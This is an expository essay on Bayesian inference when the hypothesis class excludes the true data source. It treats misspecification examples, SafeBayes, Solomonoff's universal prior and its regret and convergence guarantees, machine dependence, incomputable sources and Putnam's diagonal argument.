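# Can a universal prior protect a learner from wrong hypotheses?

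## When the hypotheses under consideration leave out the truth

A Bayesian learner, which may be a person, a statistical procedure or a computer program, uses probabilities to draw conclusions from data. It starts with a set of hypotheses about the process that produces the data, called its *hypothesis class*. Each hypothesis gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations. The learner also gives a probability to each hypothesis. These probabilities are called the *prior* before the learner takes any data into account and the *posterior* afterwards. The learner calculates the posterior using Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the data, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

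Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among hypotheses in the class. A hypothesis outside the class starts with probability zero, and multiplying zero by any number leaves it at zero, however well the hypothesis would have fitted the data. Theorems about the success of Bayesian learning therefore commonly assume *realizability*, which means that the process that produces the data is in the hypothesis class and has positive prior probability. *Misspecification* means that this process is not in the class.

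In practice, models are usually misspecified. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the statistical literature, argues that the assumptions of a Bayesian analysis almost never match exactly how the data arose, and that even using a very complex model does not rule this problem out. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, note that larger models keep improving as they train on more data, and take this as a sign that the processes behind the data are more complex than the models.

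The *log loss* of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A forecast of 50% loses one bit whether or not the event happens, and a forecast that gave 25% to the actual outcome loses two. Losses add up along a sequence because probabilities multiply. Bayes' rule therefore halves the odds of one hypothesis against another for every bit by which its total loss exceeds the other's.

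### A fair coin and two wrong biases

Suppose someone repeatedly tosses a fair coin, and the learner considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.3 or that it is 0.6. The learner gives each a prior of one half. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.3, or 2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7. A head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7, so the odds in favour of 0.6 slowly grow even though heads and tails come equally often.

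After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds are (8/7)⁵⁰, about 790 to 1, and the learner is 99.9% sure of a false hypothesis. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, they are about 10²⁹ to 1. Anyone looking at the record would notice that half the tosses came up heads, but the learner can't use this fact because the posterior only compares how well the two hypotheses have done.

This problem is different from a badly chosen prior, though the two are easy to confuse. We can see the difference by adding the fair coin to the class with a prior of one in a million and splitting the rest equally between 0.3 and 0.6.

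| Tosses, half of them heads | Class of 0.3 and 0.6: odds of 0.6 against 0.3 | Fair coin added at one in a million: odds of 0.5 against 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 2 to 1 | about 1 to 410,000 |
| 100 | about 790 to 1 | about 1 to 65,000 |
| 1,000 | about 10²⁹ to 1 | about 1,500 to 1 |

The data can overcome even a prior as low as one in a million in fewer than 700 tosses. But if the fair coin is missing from the hypotheses, more tosses only make the learner more confident in its mistake. Jewson finds the same difference in the models statisticians ordinarily use: the prior's influence fades as the sample grows, but more data generally do not correct misspecification.

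Misspecification also differs from having data that cannot separate two hypotheses. Imagine one machine that tosses a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads and reports the face, and another that tosses a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads and reports the opposite face. Both give a probability of 0.6 to every report of heads. A learner that receives only the reports, and has both machines in its class, will keep its prior odds between them for ever. Yet the class contains the truth and the forecasts are as good as forecasts can be. (A commenter on the essay by Steinhardt discussed next suggests that plentiful but uninformative data cause trouble only in a misspecified model. The two machines are a counterexample.)

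Misspecification also differs from overfitting, where a learner with too little data mistakes noise for a pattern. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* illustrates this with a straight line fitted to data from a quadratic curve. The data has more than enough points to determine the line, but the best line depends on which stretch of the curve the points came from, and a line that fits one stretch well can be badly wrong on another.

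### What the posterior settles on

In the coin example the winner was the less bad of two false hypotheses. The general measure of badness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a true process P and a hypothesis Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. In words, it is the extra log loss per observation that a forecaster who uses Q should expect, compared with one who uses P. It is zero if Q and P agree and positive otherwise. Jeon and Van Roy give the short proof that the forecast with the smallest expected log loss is also the one with the smallest divergence from the truth: the two quantities differ only by a term that does not depend on the forecast.

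For the fair coin, the divergence is 0.029 bits per toss for the hypothesis 0.6 and 0.126 bits for the hypothesis 0.3. The difference is 0.0963 bits per toss, or 9.63 bits over 100 tosses, and 2 to the power 9.63 is again about 790.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses in the class with the smallest divergence from the truth as data accumulate. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, established a result of this kind for classes too large to describe with a finite list of parameters. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by examples that giving prior weight to the neighbourhood of the closest hypothesis is not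 enough to guarantee this. The result also assumes that the source of data does not change. If the learner's own actions affect what it observes, which hypothesis is closest depends on the mix of actions, as *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) explains, so the closest hypothesis can change.

"Closest" also has a special meaning here, because a hypothesis that usually forecasts better can still count as further from the truth. Suppose a coin lands heads 99% of the time, and the class contains two hypotheses, heads always and heads 60% of the time. The always-heads hypothesis gives the better forecast on almost every toss. But it gives tails a probability of zero, so the first tail gives it an infinite loss and eliminates it, and the learner then believes the 60% hypothesis for good. Jewson describes a milder form of this in ordinary statistics, where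 removing one outlying observation, or slightly changing the probabilities a model gives to extreme values, can lead to very different conclusions.

There may also be no single closest hypothesis. Berk's limiting set can contain several, and then the posterior need not converge. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give the example of a fair coin and two equally wrong hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.2 and that it is 0.8. The odds of 0.8 against 0.2 are then 4 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. In 100 fair tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by ten or more in over a third of all runs, and a difference of ten already means odds of a million to one for one of the hypotheses. So the learner is often practically certain of one hypothesis even though both are equally wrong, and if the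 tosses continue, it will at some point become practically certain of the other.

Bayesian methods that biologists use to reconstruct evolutionary trees from real molecular sequences have long reported implausibly high probabilities for particular trees. In *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, Yang and Zhu (2018) suggest that this happens because, when the competing models are about equally wrong, the method tends to give one of them a high probability and reject the rest.

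If every hypothesis in the class is false, a posterior of 99.9% can hardly be the probability that a hypothesis is true. Jewson reviews another interpretation, due to Bissiri and colleagues, who showed that the Bayesian posterior solves an optimisation problem. Among all ways of spreading probability over the class, it minimises the sum of the average log loss on the data and the divergence from the prior. The posterior is therefore a compromise between fitting the data and staying near the prior, whether or not the truth is in the class. But its spread loses its usual meaning when the truth is left out. With enough data, a 95% interval from the posterior covers the true value in about 95% of repeated samples if the class is right, but under misspecification this no longer holds even for the closest value in the class.

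### A pattern that no coin can express

Even an infinite class of hypotheses can still leave out the truth. Suppose the sequence is 010101..., alternating forever, and the learner's class contains, for each number p between 0 and 1, the hypothesis that the symbols are independent tosses of a coin that gives 1 with probability p. Each of these hypotheses assigns a sequence a probability that depends only on how many 0s and 1s it contains, so each gives 0101 the same probability as 0011.

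The learner sees equal numbers of 0s and 1s in the alternating sequence, so its posterior concentrates around 0.5. It gives the next symbol a probability of about 50% after ten symbols, and still does after a million. Its loss is about one bit per symbol, the same as the expected loss when predicting a fair coin. A learner that predicted with the hypothesis "0 and 1 alternate, starting with 0" would have no loss. Bayesian updating has worked correctly, since a bias of 0.5 is the closest hypothesis in the class, but the learner will never predict this perfectly predictable sequence, even if more coins are added to the class.

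### When the learner misses even the best hypothesis available

In the cases so far, the learner has at least ended up with the best of its hypotheses, except when several tied for best. Grünwald and van Ommen set out to show that even this can fail in linear regression, one of the most common tools in statistics.

The task is to predict a number Y from a list of inputs. Each hypothesis in the class makes Y a weighted sum of the first *p* inputs plus random noise with the same variance everywhere. *p* ranges from 0 to 50, or from 0 to 100 in a second series, and the prior gives small values more probability. In truth, only the first four inputs matter, each with a weight of 0.1.

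Grünwald and van Ommen generated data in two ways. In the correct-model version, the noise had a variance of 1/40 at every point, so the truth was in the class. In the wrong-model version, they tossed a fair coin for each data point. If it landed heads, the point was "easy", with all inputs and Y exactly zero. If it landed tails, the point was an ordinary one with a noise variance of 1/20, which kept the average variance at 1/40. The class is now wrong only in assuming that the noise variance is the same at every point. It still contains a hypothesis with the right four weights, and that hypothesis is the closest to the truth in divergence, has the smallest expected squared error, and gives the correct expected size of its own errors. The easy points lie exactly where this hypothesis predicts, so one would expect them to be harmless.

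In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, averaged over 30 runs, standard Bayesian learning performed excellently on the correct-model data, and raising the limit from 50 inputs to 100 made practically no difference. On the wrong-model data, its squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis until the sample reached about 100 points. The posterior favoured models with far too many inputs, and the learner was overconfident about its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but later with 100 possible inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this to suggest, but not prove, that it would never recover with an unlimited number of inputs. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved that such a permanent failure occurs in a more artificial classification problem.

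The explanation is that the learner forecasts with a mixture, the average of all its hypotheses weighted by the posterior, and a mixture can behave unlike any of its components. In this experiment the mixture gave narrow forecasts where the inputs were zero, and so scored extremely well on the easy half of the data. Elsewhere its central predictions were off, but this added less log loss than the narrow forecasts had saved. In effect, the learner used surplus inputs to imitate the uneven noise that no single hypothesis in its class could express. By about the ninetieth point of one run, the mixture led the best single hypothesis by a margin that would have had a probability below e⁻³⁰, roughly one in ten trillion, if the class and prior had been right. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data.

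The learner therefore did badly on squared error because it did well on log loss. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that standard Bayesian learning is fine for someone who cares only about log loss. It fails people who want to know which inputs matter or to get the central prediction right.

### Slowing the update

Their repair is to make the learner update more slowly. In place of Bayes' rule it uses

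posterior ∝ prior × (probability of the data under the hypothesis)^η,

where η, the *learning rate*, lies between 0 and 1. At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at η = 0 the learner never learns anything. In between, the prior keeps its influence for longer, which in the regression problem keeps the learner from running off to complicated models so quickly.

The learning rate η is hard to choose. Treating it as another unknown and applying the usual Bayesian criterion fails, because that criterion favors a low log loss for the mixture and so picks values close to 1. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order for each of a range of candidate rates. At each point, it takes the slowed posterior based on the earlier points and computes the expected log loss of a *single* hypothesis drawn at random from it. It then selects the rate with the smallest total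 loss. A posterior spread over many bad hypotheses scores badly because the hypotheses are scored individually, even if their mixture predicts well.

SafeBayes did far better than standard updating on the wrong-model data. It needed about twice as many points there as on the correct-model data to reach the same accuracy, as one would expect when half the points are almost worthless. On the correct-model data, it did slightly worse than standard updating in the main experiment. In a simpler demonstration with polynomial curves and 100 points, it chose a learning rate of about 0.4.

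Grünwald and van Ommen describe their experiment's set-up as "evilly chosen" and leave open whether real data behave this way. The effects shrink, but persist, when the easy points have a small scatter. Several standard alternatives to Bayesian methods for choosing a model, including common forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data. Statisticians have since proposed other ways of setting the learning rate, such as aiming for intervals that cover the right value as often as they should. Jewson notes that a single rate cannot in general correct the uncertainty about all parameters at once.

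Slowing the learner down has a more basic limit, which the coin example shows. With η = ½, the odds for 0.6 after 100 tosses and 50 heads are about 28 to 1 instead of 790 to 1, but after 200 tosses with 100 heads they are back at 790 to 1. The slower learner still becomes falsely certain, only later, because the fair coin is still missing from its class. Slowing down worked so well in the regression problem because the class contained a good hypothesis.

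### The question

The obvious remedy is to consider every hypothesis. One commenter on Steinhardt's essay objects that a sufficiently capable learner would not go on fitting a line to a parabola, because it would consider other kinds of curve and quickly find the quadratic. That is true if the quadratic is among the hypotheses it considers. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that Bayesian learning requires an explicit choice of which hypotheses to consider and how much to believe each one beforehand. They favour the *universal prior*, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. These hypotheses include the fair coin, the alternating sequence and the regression with uneven noise. Would including everything computable remove the problem of the missing truth,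 and would it be practical to use?

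## The universal prior and what it guarantees

A hypothesis is *computable* if some program can calculate, to any desired accuracy, the probability that the hypothesis gives to any finite sequence of 0s and 1s. Solomonoff's hypothesis class contains every computable hypothesis. There are infinitely many, but each has a program that is a finite string of bits, so one can arrange the hypotheses in a single list. A learner can then give every hypothesis a positive prior probability without the total exceeding one, for example by giving 1/2 to the first, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on.

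The universal prior sets these probabilities by the length of programs. A *universal Turing machine* is a machine that can run any program, like an ordinary computer with unlimited memory. Once someone has chosen such a machine, each hypothesis Q has a shortest program that computes it. The length of that program in bits, K(Q), is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the hypothesis, and its prior probability, or weight, is

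w(Q) = 2^(−K(Q)).

Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Programs must also mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. This keeps the weights from adding up to more than one. If someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, a particular program of K bits comes up with probability 2^(−K), and the same tosses can't produce two different programs.

The learner forecasts with the weighted average of its hypotheses, as any Bayesian does:

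M(x) = Σ w(Q) · Q(x),

where x is a finite sequence and Q(x) is the probability that Q gives it. The forecast that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the sequence x followed by a 1. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, presents the weights as a combination of two old maxims, Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation consistent with the observations and Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest.

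### A machine fed with random bits

A second definition needs no list of hypotheses. Take a universal machine that prints its output one symbol at a time and never erases anything, and toss a fair coin for every bit of its input. M(x) is then the probability that the output begins with x. A particular program p of ℓ(p) bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x, leaving out those that merely add unneeded bits to the end of a shorter one.

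The two definitions agree, even though the hypotheses in the first may involve chance and each program in the second prints one fixed sequence. They agree because a universal machine can first read the description of another machine, T, and then pass the rest of its input to T. Since the rest of the input is random, it gives T's possible outputs probabilities, and these form a hypothesis. If T copies its input, the hypothesis is a fair coin. If T reads the bits in pairs and prints 0 only when both are 0, the hypothesis is a coin that gives 1 three quarters of the time. If T ignores its input and prints 010101..., the hypothesis is the alternating sequence. The random bits therefore first select a hypothesis, with short descriptions more likely than long ones, and then produce data from it, just as a weighted mixture does.

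Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* proves that the two definitions agree exactly if the weight of a hypothesis is the probability of randomly generating any of its descriptions. If only the shortest description counts, as in the formula with K(Q), they agree up to a constant factor.

### Hypotheses under which the data may end

Some machines stop printing. Suppose T reads a random bit, prints a 0 if the bit is 0, and otherwise runs forever without printing anything. Then the first symbol is 0 with probability one half, and no symbol appears with probability one half. A *semi-measure* is an assignment of probabilities that allows for this. The probabilities of the two possible next symbols can add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that the sequence ends.

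No algorithm can separate the programs that never stop printing from the rest, so Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous, included the semi-measures. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, considers them mainly a formal necessity, and Hutter tells readers uneasy about them that they can ignore the technicality.

The larger class contains the mixture M itself, so each version of M is one of the hypotheses in the other, with some positive weight. Each version therefore gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, which is why the two agree up to a constant factor.

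### From dominance to a bound on regret

A mixture *dominates* a hypothesis if it gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Every Bayesian mixture dominates each of its own hypotheses, and the main guarantee follows from this in a few lines. Let Q be a hypothesis with weight w. The mixture is a sum of terms, one of which is w · Q(x), and none of the others is negative. So

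M(x) ≥ w · Q(x).

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ Q(x) − log₂ w.

The left side is the learner's total log loss on the sequence x, because M(x) is the product of the probabilities that the learner gave to the successive symbols. In the same way, −log₂ Q(x) is the total loss of someone who forecast with Q from the start. The learner's *regret* against Q is its own total loss minus that of Q, so

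regret ≤ −log₂ w.

The universal prior gives hypothesis Q the weight w = 2^(−K(Q)), so the learner's total loss exceeds Q's by at most K(Q) bits, however long the sequence.

This derivation does not depend on where the sequence came from, so the bound holds on every sequence, including one that an opponent has chosen to make the learner predict badly. It also holds for small classes. For example, when the fair coin started with a prior of one in a million, its handicap was about 20 bits.

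Now take the sequence 010101..., which no learner with only coins in its class can predict. Assume the shortest program for it has 20 bits. That program's weight is then 2^(−20), again about one in a million. The alternating hypothesis has no loss on this sequence, so the universal learner's total loss cannot exceed 20 bits. The table compares this with a learner that initially spreads its probability evenly over all coin biases.

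| Symbols seen | Total loss with the coin class (bits) | Total loss with the universal prior (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.4 | at most 20 |
| 20 | 21.9 | at most 20 |
| 100 | 103.0 | at most 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,004.7 | at most 20 |

The universal learner is certain to be ahead after 20 symbols, and its lead then grows by about one bit per symbol forever. If the data had come from a coin, the universal learner would have lost little by considering all the other hypotheses, because the coin learner's forecasts are computable and the universal learner can fall behind them by at most the length of the program that produces them.

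### Convergence to the true probabilities

Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018) distinguishes two goals for a universal method. Universal optimality means doing almost as well as any other method on whatever data arrive, and universal reliability means doing almost as well as someone who knew the process behind the data. The regret bound gives universal optimality relative to computable methods. Solomonoff proved universal reliability for computable sources in 1978.

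Suppose the data come from a computable source P that never stops producing symbols. At each step t, take the difference between the learner's probability for a symbol and the true probability, given the symbols so far. Square it, and add the squares for 0 and 1. In the form in which Rathmanner and Hutter state the theorem, the expected total over all steps is finite:

Σₜ E[ Σₐ ( M(a | past) − P(a | past) )² ] ≤ K(P) · ln 2 + a constant.

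Here a is 0 or 1, and E is the average over the sequences that P can produce. The proof, which Lang sets out step by step, begins with the regret bound. The learner's average regret against P over the first n symbols is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of M from P on those symbols, so this divergence is at most K(P) bits, up to the constant. Because log losses add up, it is also the sum of the expected divergences of the single forecasts. For each forecast, the sum of the squared differences is at most the divergence in natural-logarithm units, and converting from bits to those units gives the factor ln 2. The bound is the same for every n, so it also holds for the infinite sum.

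An infinite sum of positive terms can be finite only if the terms shrink to zero, so with probability one the learner's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. For example, if the source has a 100-bit program and we ignore the constant, the total is at most 69. A forecast that is off by ten percentage points contributes 0.02, so the expected number of forecasts at least that far off is at most about 3,500, however long the learner runs.

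Having the true source in the class also removes a concern raised by Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, where a learner did well on log loss and badly on squared error. Hutter proves that the guarantee then extends to every loss function with values between 0 and 1, provided the learner picks the forecast with the smallest expected loss. The square root of the learner's expected total loss is at most √(2 · K(P) · ln 2) greater than that of a forecaster who knows the source, or about 5.3 for a 20-bit source. If the informed forecaster expects to lose 10,000 units, the learner should expect to lose at most about 11,080, and the ratio approaches one as the losses grow.

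### A law that an even prior can never confirm

A hypothesis can be missing even from a class that appears to contain it. Hutter's example is the law that all ravens are black. Applied to this example, the model that Bayes and Laplace used records a black raven as 1 and any other as 0, treats the ravens as independent draws, and spreads the prior evenly over all proportions of black ravens between 0 and 1. After n black ravens and no others, it gives a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) that the next one is black, which looks sensible. Laplace applied the same rule to sunrises. Supposing that the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days, he put the probability that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

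But the law that all ravens are black holds only if the proportion is exactly 1. A prior spread evenly over an interval gives any single point a probability of zero, so the law's posterior stays at zero however many black ravens are observed. After n ravens, all black, the probability that the next k are also black is (n+1)/(n+k+1), which falls to zero as k grows. Assuming a finite population helps little. If there are a million ravens and someone has seen 1,000, all black, the model gives a probability of about 0.1% that the rest are black too.

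The learner can fix this by putting some probability on the point itself. If the law starts with a probability of one half and the even spread gets the other half, the law's posterior after n black ravens is (n+1)/(n+2), or 99.9% after 1,000. The probability that the next raven is an exception drops from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. A single white raven refutes the law, and the learner then continues as if it had used the even prior from the start. The learner could do the same for a fair coin and for a die that shows six a sixth of the time. The universal prior does this for every proportion that a program can compute, and it gives a lot of weight to 1 because a very short program can compute it.

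The universal prior therefore rules out misspecification for any source where a program can compute the probability of the next symbol from the symbols so far. Nobody has to know the program. The observations need not be independent, and the source may change over time if it does so in a computable way. The regression with uneven noise also qualifies, once its numbers are written in binary to a fixed precision. Sources that no program can compute have no weight of their own. No prior helps a learner tell apart hypotheses that give the same probabilities to all data, like the two coin-tossing machines.

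### Errors that come late

The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Suppose a sequence consists of a million 1s followed by 0s forever, and a 40-bit program generates it. The learner will forecast the 1s almost perfectly, and will be almost sure of another 1 when the first 0 arrives. That one symbol may account for much of the 40 bits of error that the theorem allows. A million successful forecasts therefore don't guarantee that the next one will be right.

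Hutter did find a bound for single forecasts, but it is weak. After n 1s in a row, the probability that the learner gives to a 0 is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. Round numbers have short programs, so in an example from Rathmanner and Hutter, the learner considers an exception more likely after 1,000,000 black ravens than after 982,093. The program "print 1 a million times, then print 0" is fairly short and still fits the data. Hutter finds this odd but not absurd, and points out that people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000. The probabilities of an exception also have a finite sum, so they cannot be large very often. For independent draws such as coin tosses, he reports a better result, in which the expected error of the nth forecast shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

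The total can also be a poor guide to future error. If every observation is the same photograph, which takes a million bits to describe, the theorem allows something like a million errors, although anyone who has seen the photograph a few times will expect it again. Hutter calls the bound useless here and gives a sharper one for future errors. It replaces K(P) with the length of the shortest program that computes the source when given the data so far, plus K(n), where n is the number of observations. Once the photograph has been observed, that program is very short.

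### The choice of machine

The 20 bits assumed for the alternating sequence depend on the machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads an interpreter, a program that translates between them. Switching machines therefore changes the length of every shortest program by at most the length of an interpreter. That length is the same for every sequence, but it can be arbitrarily large, depending on the two machines.

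Suppose a machine reads the first bit of its input and, if it is 1, copies the rest of the input to the output, which amounts to tossing a fair coin. If the input begins with a billion 0s, the machine passes whatever comes next to an ordinary universal machine. On any other input it prints nothing. This machine is universal, since it can run any program after a billion 0s, so every theorem in this section applies to it. But its prior gives the fair coin a weight of at least one half and the alternating sequence a weight of about 2^(−1,000,000,000). A learner with this prior, watching 010101..., will give the next symbol a probability of about 50% for roughly the first billion symbols, which is no better than the learner that had only coins in its class.

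Sterkenburg explains how this fits with the common claim that the choice of machine hardly matters. For any two fixed machines, the difference in program length per symbol shrinks to zero as the sequence grows. But if the machines are chosen after the sequence is fixed, the ratio of the probabilities they give it "can be literally anything".

Hutter admits that forecasts for short sequences can be arbitrary, but replies that natural machines need only short interpreters and that a learner should not start from an empty record. If the learner first reads all existing scientific knowledge and then the new data, the whole sequence is long, and the choice among reasonable machines matters much less. That seems right for machines that resemble real programming languages. But only the restriction to "reasonable" machines excludes the machine with the billion 0s, and none of the theorems requires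 that restriction. Sterkenburg says that an argument for one machine over another has to come from outside the theory and will look much like an argument for particular assumptions about the data.

### What the extra hypotheses cost

Rathmanner and Hutter favour the universal prior, but for ordinary Bayesian work they recommend the smallest class of hypotheses that contains the truth. Prior probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so every unnecessary hypothesis leaves less probability for the relevant ones and raises the limit on the learner's regret. Someone who knows that a coin is either fair or has a 0.6 chance of heads can give each hypothesis a probability of one half, which limits regret to one bit. With the universal prior, the limit is the length of the program for the right coin.

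They make an exception for universal induction because hardly any hypothesis can be dismissed in advance. Leaving the truth out of the class is also worse than making the class too large, because it can add a bit of loss per symbol forever, while the extra size adds only a fixed number of bits. Hutter shows that even this fixed loss is bounded relative to a specialist's prior. If some other computable prior gives the true source P a weight of w′, then K(P) is at most −log₂ w′ plus the length of a program for that prior, up to a constant. A specialist who can state a good prior briefly is therefore never far ahead, though whether the statement is brief again depends on the machine.

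### Whether simplicity does the work

Rathmanner and Hutter see the universal prior as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor. They start by treating all programs of the same length, say exactly 100 bits, as equally likely. If a program needs only 10 bits, the other 90 can be anything, so 2⁹⁰ of the 100-bit programs do the same thing. For a program that needs 20 bits, the number is 2⁸⁰. The shorter program is therefore 1,024 times as probable, even though the starting assumption includes no preference for short programs. Lang argues similarly that if a random program computes our world, we should expect simple laws.

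Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why the method succeeds. The derivation of the regret bound relied on Q having a positive weight, not on the length of its program. If the alternating sequence had a weight of 2^(−200) and some convoluted hypothesis had a weight of one half, the forecasts would still converge for every computable source. He adds that the random input need not come from a fair coin. If a biased coin gives 1 nine times in ten, an input of ten 1s has a probability of 35% and an input of three 0s has a probability of 0.1%, so the shorter input is less likely. Yet across all suitable universal machines, the biased coin yields exactly the same collection of universal mixtures as the fair one, and all these mixtures have the dominance property.

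Any prior over infinitely many programs must give very little weight to nearly all the long ones, because at most a thousand hypotheses can each have a weight of one in a thousand or more. A defender of the razor can answer that some preference for simplicity is therefore unavoidable, but the same arithmetic applies to priors that nobody would call simple. Sterkenburg points out that any forecasting method favours short descriptions under some scheme for describing data. The arithmetic does not show that any one scheme is right.

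Sterkenburg has the better argument about the guarantee, because the proof does not rely on simplicity. Program length affects the speed of learning by determining whether the learner masters a source after 20 bits of loss or a billion. A preference for short programs on a familiar machine will help if the processes people meet tend to have short programs on that machine. That may well be so, but it is an empirical claim that the theorems do not establish.

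## Truths that even a universal prior leaves out

The universal prior removes misspecification only if a program can calculate the probabilities behind the data. Hutter thinks this is safe to assume, because a physical system that no program could reproduce would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines can carry out any calculation that follows fixed rules. But the thesis is only about calculation, and the learner needs a stronger claim about nature, which Sterkenburg finds hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

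The data need not be computable. There are far more infinite sequences than programs, so with probability one, no program can print a given infinite sequence of fair coin tosses. The learner can still handle such a sequence because the fair coin is a computable hypothesis. Problems can arise only when no program can calculate the source's probabilities.

### Incomputable sources

Suppose someone lists all programs and writes a 1 for each program that eventually stops and a 0 for each that runs forever. No program can print this whole sequence, but the universal learner predicts it well on average. Anyone who knows how many of the first million programs stop can run them side by side until that many have stopped, then fill in all million symbols. Writing down a number up to a million takes about 20 bits, so a program can print the first million symbols if it contains two such numbers, the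 count and the million itself. The learner's total loss on those symbols is therefore at most a few dozen bits plus the length of the program's instructions.

The universal learner does much worse on the binary digits of a number that Gregory Chaitin called Omega. Omega is the probability that a universal machine stops when fair coin tosses determine each bit of its program. No program can shorten Omega's digits by more than a fixed number of bits, so the learner loses about one bit per digit, as it would on coin tosses. Yet the digits are fixed, and a hypothesis that listed them would have no loss. The learner with only coins in its class had the same problem with 010101...

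Hutter answers the worry about incomputable sources with the example of a coin whose probability of heads is an incomputable number. The universal prior gives this coin no weight, but a learner can forecast the tosses well without knowing the bias. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of (h+1)/(n+2) after h heads in n tosses. If the bias is near one half, the rule's expected loss after 1,000 tosses is about 4 bits higher than that of someone who knows the bias, and after a million tosses it is about 9 bits higher. Because Laplace's rule is computable, the universal learner can fall behind it by at most a fixed number of bits.

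In general, Hutter's condition is that some computable forecaster R satisfies

D_n(P‖R) / n → 0,

where P is the source and D_n is the Kullback–Leibler divergence on the first n symbols. In words, R's expected extra loss per symbol, compared with a forecaster who knows the source, must shrink to zero. The universal learner's expected extra loss is then at most a fixed number of bits greater than R's, so it shrinks to zero per symbol too.

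Hutter says that the universal prior performs well, and "actually better", in non-computable environments. This is true only in comparison with priors whose forecasts a program can calculate. None of these beats the universal prior by more than a fixed number of bits, and many fall steadily behind it when the source is computable. The bound doesn't help with Omega, where every computable forecaster loses about a bit per digit, so matching the best of them gives no useful predictions.

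### Competing with every algorithm

One can also settle for what Sterkenburg calls universal optimality, which requires no assumption about nature. Any forecasting method that statisticians can use is a program, even if nature itself is not computable. The regret bound covers all of these methods on every sequence, including Omega. So although nobody can show that the universal learner will succeed, it will have a low loss wherever some algorithm does.

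Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove that induction will work, and tried to show that it works if any method does. His method, which projects observed frequencies into the future, convinced few philosophers. The universal learner has a better claim to work if any method does, since it is compared with every computable method.

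The guarantee is about total loss, though, and it would be a mistake to read more into it. One might hope that whenever some algorithm's forecasts converge to the right symbols, the universal learner's forecasts do so as well. Sterkenburg points out that this is too much to ask of a mixture in general. For any two versions of the universal learner, there are even sequences on which their forecasts never come together. (These sequences must be incomputable, because on a computable one both versions converge to the truth.)

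### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that rules out the universal learner as a method statisticians can use. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam required that such a logic eventually detect every computable pattern and that a program be able to carry it out, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements.

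Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. Suppose that a program calculates a learner's forecasts. We can then construct a sequence that the learner never masters:

1. Run the program on the empty record to find the probability it gives to a 1.
2. If this probability is at most one half, make the first symbol a 1. Otherwise make it a 0.
3. Run the program on the record so far, choose the next symbol in the same way, and repeat this step forever.

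The learner never assigns more than 50% probability to the symbol that comes next, so it loses at least one bit on every symbol. But the sequence is computable, because the three steps are a program only slightly longer than the learner's. The hypothesis that this program produces the data has no loss, so the learner's regret against it is at least n bits after n symbols, and no fixed bound can hold.

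The table applies these steps to Laplace's rule.

| Record so far | Probability that Laplace's rule gives to 1 | Next symbol | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 1.32 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 1.22 |

The result is an alternating sequence, the pattern that no coin could express. The learner's designer could add the alternating hypothesis to the class. The enlarged learner would then learn this sequence, but it would be a different program, and the same three steps would produce another sequence that it could not learn.

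A mixture of all computable hypotheses has bounded regret against each of them, so it can't be computable and therefore lies outside the class it covers.

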